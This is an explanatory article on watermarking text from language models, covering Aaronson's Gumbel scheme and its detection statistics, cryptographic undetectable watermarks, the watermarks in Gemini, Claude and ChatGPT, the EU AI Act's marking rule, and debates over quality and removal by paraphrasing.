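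More generally, the mean score is *H*<sub>1/*p*</sub> when the scheme chooses a token of probability *p*. This holds even if 1/*p* is not a whole number, with *H*<sub>*x*</sub> defined as *ψ*(*x* + 1) + *γ*, where *ψ* is the digamma function and *γ* is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Aaronson mentioned both in his 2022 lecture.

### How much text the detector needs

On average, the score per token in watermarked text is at least 1 + (*π*²/6 − 1) times the entropy, or about 1 plus 0.64 times the entropy. Aaronson stated this in a talk without a proof, and *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) supplied one. The excess over 1 accumulates in proportion to the number of tokens, but the random variation in the total grows only as its square root. A long enough text therefore separates the two cases. By Aaronson's theorem, the number of tokens needed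 grows as

(1/entropy²) × log(1/error),

where the entropy is the average per token and the error is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict.

Suppose every choice is between two equally likely tokens. The score per token then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25 with the watermark, and a mean and variance of 1 without it. Suppose also that the detector may wrongly flag 0.1% of human texts and miss 0.1% of watermarked ones. If the total scores are normally distributed in both cases, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations from each mean. For *N* tokens this gives 0.5√*N* = 3.09 × (1 + √1.25), so *N* is about 170.

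If only one token in five offers such a choice and the rest are forced, the difference between the means shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and the detector needs about 3,900 tokens. Cutting the entropy to a fifth therefore requires 23 times as much text. When every token offers two equal options, reducing both error rates from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the requirement only from 170 tokens to about 400.

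Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. In November 2022 Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for "a reasonable signal" that a text came from GPT. This is much closer to the first case than the second, which suggests the text had plenty of entropy, but the comparison is loose because he did not give an error rate.

The watermark is harder to detect in other kinds of text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues tested the same selection rule, with a different source of random numbers, on Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected the watermark in only about a quarter of the model's replies, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

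Aaronson thinks most computer code has enough entropy to watermark, in its variable names, spacing and choices such as whether to write *a* + *b* or *b* + *a*. A reader replied that automatic formatters standardize the spacing and that models copy the conventions of the existing code.

A better detector could reduce the amount of text needed without changing how the model writes. In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) replaced Aaronson's score with one that gives more weight to values of *r* very close to 1. If every token carries a little entropy, the text needed with the new score grows roughly as 1/entropy instead of 1/entropy². Lattimore proved that no watermark whose detector works without the model can do much better. In brief tests on real language, though, the new score did slightly worse than Aaronson's.

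Lattimore also suggested using a second model that needs little compute to guess which tokens were forced, and leaving those tokens out of the score. In the one-in-five example, with perfect guesses, the detector would need about 860 tokens instead of 3,900. A low score from any detector can't prove that a person wrote the text, because a model's answer with almost no entropy also scores low.

### The length of the *n*-gram and the key

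In early 2023 Aaronson and Kirchner were using *n* = 5. If *n* were 1, the scheme would favour the same words everywhere, and users might notice. If it were 500, the detector could not recognise a 20-token excerpt. A large *n* also makes the signal more fragile, because changing one token alters every *n*-gram that contains it. With *n* = 5, changing every twentieth token alters a quarter of the *n*-grams. Aaronson's rule of thumb was that if people might change one word in *K*, *n* should be as large as possible while staying below *K*.

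OpenAI could keep the key secret or publish it. With a public key, anyone could check a text for the watermark without going through OpenAI. But a cheat could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the watermark, and a malicious competitor could put the watermark on offensive text and blame OpenAI for it. A secret key makes both harder, but outsiders have to trust the company's answer. Filan gave the example of police asking whether GPT had helped with a terrorist's letter, a case where answering yes would embarrass OpenAI.

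Aaronson would have preferred a pair of keys, a private one for inserting the watermark and a public one for checking it, but in 2023 he did not know how to build such a scheme. Cryptographers have since proposed publicly detectable schemes, as Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang (2026) mention in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

### Whether the watermark changes the text

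Aaronson said that the watermark causes no loss of quality, which surprised people when he explained it. The best-known alternative, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, does change the model's probabilities, by dividing the vocabulary pseudorandomly into green and red tokens and making the green ones more likely.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) compares Aaronson's and Kirchenbauer's schemes on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters had an average score of 20.45 without a watermark. Depending on the settings, it averaged between 20.44 and 20.50 with Aaronson's watermark and between 18.65 and 19.71 with Kirchenbauer's.

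These benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, so they would not reveal a loss of variety. The proof that the probabilities stay the same applies to one choice with fresh random numbers. The same *n* − 1 tokens always produce the same values of *r*, so if the probabilities are also the same, the scheme makes the same choice. A user who repeatedly asked the model to toss a coin, in exactly the same words, could get heads every time.

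This is why Kuditipudi and colleagues object that Aaronson's scheme systematically biases a model's output, and they give examples of prompts where the bias is clearly noticeable. Their method takes its random numbers from a long secret list, starting at a random place for each answer. This exactly preserves the model's distribution within any one answer shorter than the list. The detector has to search for the place on the list that best matches the text. Different answers can still use overlapping parts of the list, but the effect was not noticeable in practice, even with a list of 256 entries.

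Aaronson's simpler remedy was to mix in some truly random choices and accept a weaker signal. His claim about quality is sound for an ordinary answer that a user reads once, but it does not cover everything a user could observe by asking repeatedly.

Repetition also makes the detector less reliable, as Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*. Even human text contains repeated phrases. Mark Antony's speech about Brutus in *Julius Caesar* repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens, and a nine-token phrase contains five *n*-grams of length 5. If these *n*-grams happen to have high values of *r*, a simple detector counts them again at each repetition and flags human text more often than its stated error rate allows. The best detector that Cai and colleagues derived for the Gumbel scheme counts each repeated *n*-gram only once.

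### Undetectable and robust watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir set a stricter standard than preserving the probability of each token. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after submitting many prompts of its choice. No efficient test of quality can therefore find a difference. Aaronson's scheme meets this standard only as long as nobody sees two outputs that share a run of tokens of a certain length.

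Christ and colleagues avoid repeated inputs by waiting until the text is unlikely to occur again. Their scheme treats text as a string of bits and at first chooses them in the ordinary random way. Meanwhile, it adds up the empirical entropy, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability of the text so far. In an example from their slides, the opening of an essay on music and mathematics has 40 bits of empirical entropy. The model had less than about one chance in a trillion of producing exactly that opening, so it is very unlikely to produce it again.

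The scheme then feeds this opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, which produces a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each later bit. If the model gives the next bit a probability *p* of being 1, the scheme writes 1 when *u* is at most *p* and 0 otherwise. The detector tries every possible location for the opening, recomputes the numbers, and checks whether the bits that follow match them more closely than chance would explain. In the full version, each block of text provides the input for the next, so an excerpt with two complete blocks is enough for detection. A very predictable answer gets no watermark because it doesn't contain enough entropy.

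The security proof requires only that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. But if someone changes a single token in a block, the detector can no longer recompute the numbers for the next block. Aaronson's scheme uses short *n*-grams, so it tolerates such edits much better.

In 2024 Christ and Gunn found a way to combine undetectability with robustness. They used a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose messages look random to anyone without the key. The model's choices follow one of these messages as closely as its probabilities allow, and the detector can recover the message even if many bits are wrong. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) points out that they did not implement the method or test it on language models.

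These codes also required a lot of entropy when the vocabulary was large. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), Mazor, Morgan and Pass reduced the requirement to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, regardless of vocabulary size. One bit is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Their watermark is undetectable and survives if someone replaces fewer than half of the tokens, selected at random, for example with synonyms. The proof assumes that it is very hard to solve a large system of equations in bits when some of the given answers are wrong, a problem called learning parity with noise.

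No scheme can withstand an opponent who may change any half of the tokens in such text. Suppose a model writes a long string of zeros and ones, each with probability 1/2. The opponent can produce at least half of all possible strings by changing at most half of the digits. Either at least one of these strings escapes detection, or the detector flags at least half of all random strings as watermarked.

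Even below that limit, deliberate edits are harder to handle than random ones. Mazor and colleagues can guarantee detection after a small fraction of arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions, but only under a newer, non-standard assumption about codes.

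## From OpenAI's prototype to watermarks in Gemini and Claude

OpenAI had a working prototype of the Gumbel scheme in November 2022, the month it launched ChatGPT, but never built it into a product. Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers disliking a watermark and leaving for a competitor without one. By then Google had put a similar watermark into Gemini, and Anthropic had announced one for Claude to comply with a new EU law.

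### Why OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal investigated the decision in August 2024 and reported that OpenAI had debated the project for about two years and had been able to release the tool for about a year (OODA Loop reproduced the article's opening). "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider said. According to the summary in Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns*, the tool was 99.9% effective on substantial amounts of ChatGPT's text.

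Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the Journal's survey figures were the key to the decision. In an April 2023 survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% expected such technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

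That last answer describes a collective-action problem. A company that watermarks alone may lose customers, and the public gains little because anyone determined to cheat can use another company's model. If every company watermarked, users would have less reason to switch. The 30% figure is based on what people said they would do and may overstate what they would have done, but it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait.

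OpenAI gave different reasons in a 4 August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local edits, but that bad actors could easily get around it by rewriting the whole text, for example with a translation system. It also feared that a watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The detector would correctly identify their use of ChatGPT, unlike a classifier that mistakes their own writing for AI text. The harm would come from readers who treat any use as cheating.

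The company added that even a low false positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of text. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million human-written essays would yield a thousand false alarms. A stricter threshold can reduce that number with little loss of detection when texts are long and have plenty of entropy, but the loss is greater for short texts.

Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem by requiring watermarks. In 2025 he told a reader that the state had passed a law that covered audiovisual content but exempted text. That law is SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, though he called it AB 3211, a bill that failed in the state senate in 2024. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

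### Google's keyed tournament

Google DeepMind put its watermark, SynthID-Text, into Gemini without any such law requiring it. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, October 2024). Like the Gumbel scheme, SynthID-Text computes pseudorandom numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. The Gumbel scheme gives each candidate token one such number and chooses the next token in a single step, while SynthID-Text chooses it through a knockout tournament among candidates.

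The server draws candidate tokens at random according to the network's probabilities, so a likely token may enter the tournament many times. For each round, the keyed function gives every token a new bit, either 0 or 1. Candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and a coin toss breaks ties. The winners advance until one candidate remains.

Suppose two tokens, "grey" and "overcast", are equally likely, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If the key assigns "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 3/4. If the bits are reversed, its chance is 1/4, and if they are equal, it is 1/2. Averaged over the four equally likely pairs of bits, its chance is still 1/2. But 62.5% of winning tokens have a bit of 1, compared with 50% of tokens in text without the watermark.

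In general, one round changes a token's probability from *p* to *p*(1 + *g* − *G*), where *g* is the token's bit and *G* is the average of all the tokens' bits, weighted by their probabilities. Over many keys, *g* and *G* both average 1/2, so the probability stays at *p* on average. A tournament of 30 rounds, the number DeepMind used, would need about a billion candidates, but the server can save computation by applying the formula 30 times instead.

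The detector recomputes the 30 bits for each token and checks whether the text contains more ones than chance would produce. Like Aaronson's detector, it doesn't need the prompt. Early rounds provide more evidence than later rounds because each round leaves less choice for the next. To limit bias from repeated phrases, SynthID-Text can skip the watermark wherever the same preceding tokens have already occurred.

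DeepMind tested whether users noticed any difference by serving watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic. It compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in these rates, and says that human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

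With a sample that large, a substantial loss of quality would probably have shown up. But the thumbs-up ratings measured satisfaction with individual answers. They can't show whether people would leave once they knew others could detect their use of AI, which was OpenAI's worry.

Google also restricted who could run the detector. Academics who wanted to check their students' essays had to apply for access, so the watermark was of limited use to the colleagues who kept asking Aaronson for help. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Google's detector public in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*, but checking Gemini's text requires Google's key, and developers can use the published SynthID-Text code only to mark and check text with their own keys.

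### The European requirement

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

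Systems already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, traces this four-month transition to an amending law called the Digital Omnibus.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties, and those that follow it are presumed to comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, and 82 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the part on marking. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a study of text watermarking after the AI Act, notes that the code accepts watermarks as one suitable technique and commits signatories to providing detection. According to the United Nations University, the code's glossary leaves out texts of fewer than 200 tokens.

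Under the law, a company that watermarks in Europe no longer does so alone, which changes the position OpenAI described in its surveys. But the law has not yet produced a common way to check a text. A European Commission (2026) study of marking techniques defined interoperability as the feasibility of unified detection that does not depend on the provider or technology. Claude's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini, so a teacher who knows only that a student might have used AI would need access to several detectors.

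### Claude's watermark

In its post of 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text and credited Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of this family of methods. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because the company had no lasting way to limit it to one region. The watermark covers text from supported models in Anthropic's own products and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It contains nothing that identifies the user, the organisation or the conversation.

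A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude translates a text that a person wrote, the watermark runs throughout the translation because Claude chose all the words. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for the watermark to be detected, may have been heavily edited, or may come from another company's model.

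Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts. The objection is right about the policy, but the effect should usually be small. Claude has almost no choice of words when it only corrects the commas in a person's sentences, so the detector may not find the watermark. Detection becomes more likely if a user asks for proofreading and Claude rewrites whole sentences.

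Anthropic promised a detection API, an interface through which other people's software could check a text. Aaronson understood that anyone could use it. In early December it was still in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that have to check their own output. Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

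It has made more progress with its older models. The same page lists watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, although six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Aaronson told EUobserver he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, 2 December 2026).

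### OpenAI's second attempt

On 5 October 2026, four years after Aaronson devised the Gumbel scheme, OpenAI announced its own text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It still called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, which would put the watermark in place before the transition period ended. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, but developers anywhere can turn it on for certain models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

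The method, textGrain, is closely related to Aaronson's. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes keyed random numbers with a Gumbel distribution and a detector that uses the same score as Aaronson's. Unlike Aaronson's method, textGrain has an entropy budget, which limits how much of the randomness in the model's output the key may control. This preserves more of the ordinary randomness but makes the watermark harder to detect.

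In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The Journal's higher figure of 99.9% was for an earlier method and for substantial amounts of text.

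OpenAI's regional approach also leaves part of the collective-action problem unsolved. An American who objects to Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, whose text has none by default. The EU has made watermarking a burden that AI companies share in Europe, but Anthropic bears it alone, or with Google, elsewhere.

### The dispute over adulterated writing

Anthropic's announcement drew far more anger than Google's watermark had. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, called the watermark an adulteration of the text and a perversion of writing. In a passage quoted by one of Aaronson's readers, he found it "patently offensive" that anything except his own needs should influence text generated for him. In a follow-up, he accepted that the watermark might change only the source of randomness, but thought a detectable signal in the choice of words was highly unlikely to leave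 the meaning unaffected.

Aaronson replied that Gruber was an ignoramus on this subject. He argued that there is no original document for the watermark to spoil, because the model produces a probability distribution over possible texts and the server has to pick one. An ordinary user cannot tell a pseudorandom pick from a truly random one. One reader offered a kinder explanation for the mistake, noting that Gruber had linked to a page that mainly demonstrated the red-green watermark, which does change the probabilities.

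Mowshowitz thinks many critics imagine that a model has one true answer, which any change must make worse. If models did have one, the critics would be right. He answers the complaint about whose needs count by arguing that companies make thousands of decisions about a model for reasons other than one customer's wishes, including legal duties and preventing harm, and that customers rarely object to the decisions they can't see.

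The mathematics and the Gemini test support Aaronson and Mowshowitz on quality. They don't settle Gruber's other complaint, that a tool he pays for should not leave evidence for other people to find, because even a perfect watermark would do that. Someone can accept the proof and still reject the watermark on grounds of privacy and control, which the word "adulteration" obscures.

### Removing the watermark

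All these companies accept that enough rewriting removes the signal. Zhang, Barak and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions this is true of every possible watermark, including ones nobody has invented yet. They assume that an attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt;
- make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead from one good answer to almost any other in a reasonable time.

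The attacker keeps the changes that preserve quality and discards the rest. After enough steps, the text is almost independent of the model's original. The detector will then flag it about as often as any good answer chosen without knowledge of the key, and a useful detector must rarely flag those. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. Every text kept traces of its origin even after hundreds of edits, so the edits did not produce a text independent of the original in a reasonable time. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only those where people confirmed that the quality was intact.

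These results weaken the theorem as a description of what attackers can do today, though better models may become better judges. They are less reassuring about watermarks in use, because attackers don't have to follow the proof's procedure. Simply having another model translate or reword the text already defeats many token-based schemes.

Semantic watermarks are meant to survive such rewording by putting the signal in the meaning. In SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, a key marks some regions of a mathematical map of sentence meanings as valid. The model generates candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region. A paraphrase tends to stay in the same region, so the signal often survives, but generating the rejected sentences takes extra computation. The impossibility theorem also applies to semantic watermarks, but Aaronson says recent work on them seems to succeed,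 although without theoretical guarantees.

### Whether a removable watermark is worth having

Mowshowitz argues that it is, because most people won't bother to remove it. His evidence is Pangram. Anyone could keep editing an AI text until Pangram classified it as human, but he says almost nobody does, and people get caught. A student who removed a watermark would also show a clear intention to deceive. One who rewrote the whole essay in their own words would have done much of the work the teacher wanted.

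According to Stan, opponents argue that the watermark catches honest users but misses people who deliberately evade it. Mike Masnick similarly complains in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the burden falls on people who use the tools properly. Mowshowitz concedes that determined cheats could also use a model without a watermark, then cite the negative result in their defence.

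His evidence from Pangram misses people who evade detection successfully, since nobody notices them. Still, the argument is convincing for casual cheating, where a little extra effort deters many people. It is much weaker for the propagandists Aaronson also had in mind in 2022, who can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers and leave the watermark out. Watermarking mostly deprives them of the convenience of using the leading commercial models.

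Access to the detector involves the same trade-off as a public key. The current restrictions make it harder for cheaters to test their edits, but they also exclude many of the people the watermark could help.

### Detectors that need no key

Pangram needs no key, so it can check text from many companies' models, including those without a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram into its product. Mowshowitz says Pangram is also good at not flagging human text that an AI has only lightly changed.

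*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram with other detectors. On medium-length and long passages, Pangram's rates of false positives and missed AI texts were both close to zero. This is further evidence against Aaronson's forecast about classifiers.

But such rates come from tests on particular models and writers, and may change when either does. For example, a company could train a model to write with fewer recognisable habits. A watermark doesn't depend on the model's style, and people can calculate its false-positive rate in advance. This makes it firmer evidence than a judgement about style when someone is accused of cheating, although a positive result still wouldn't show how much of the work the AI had done.
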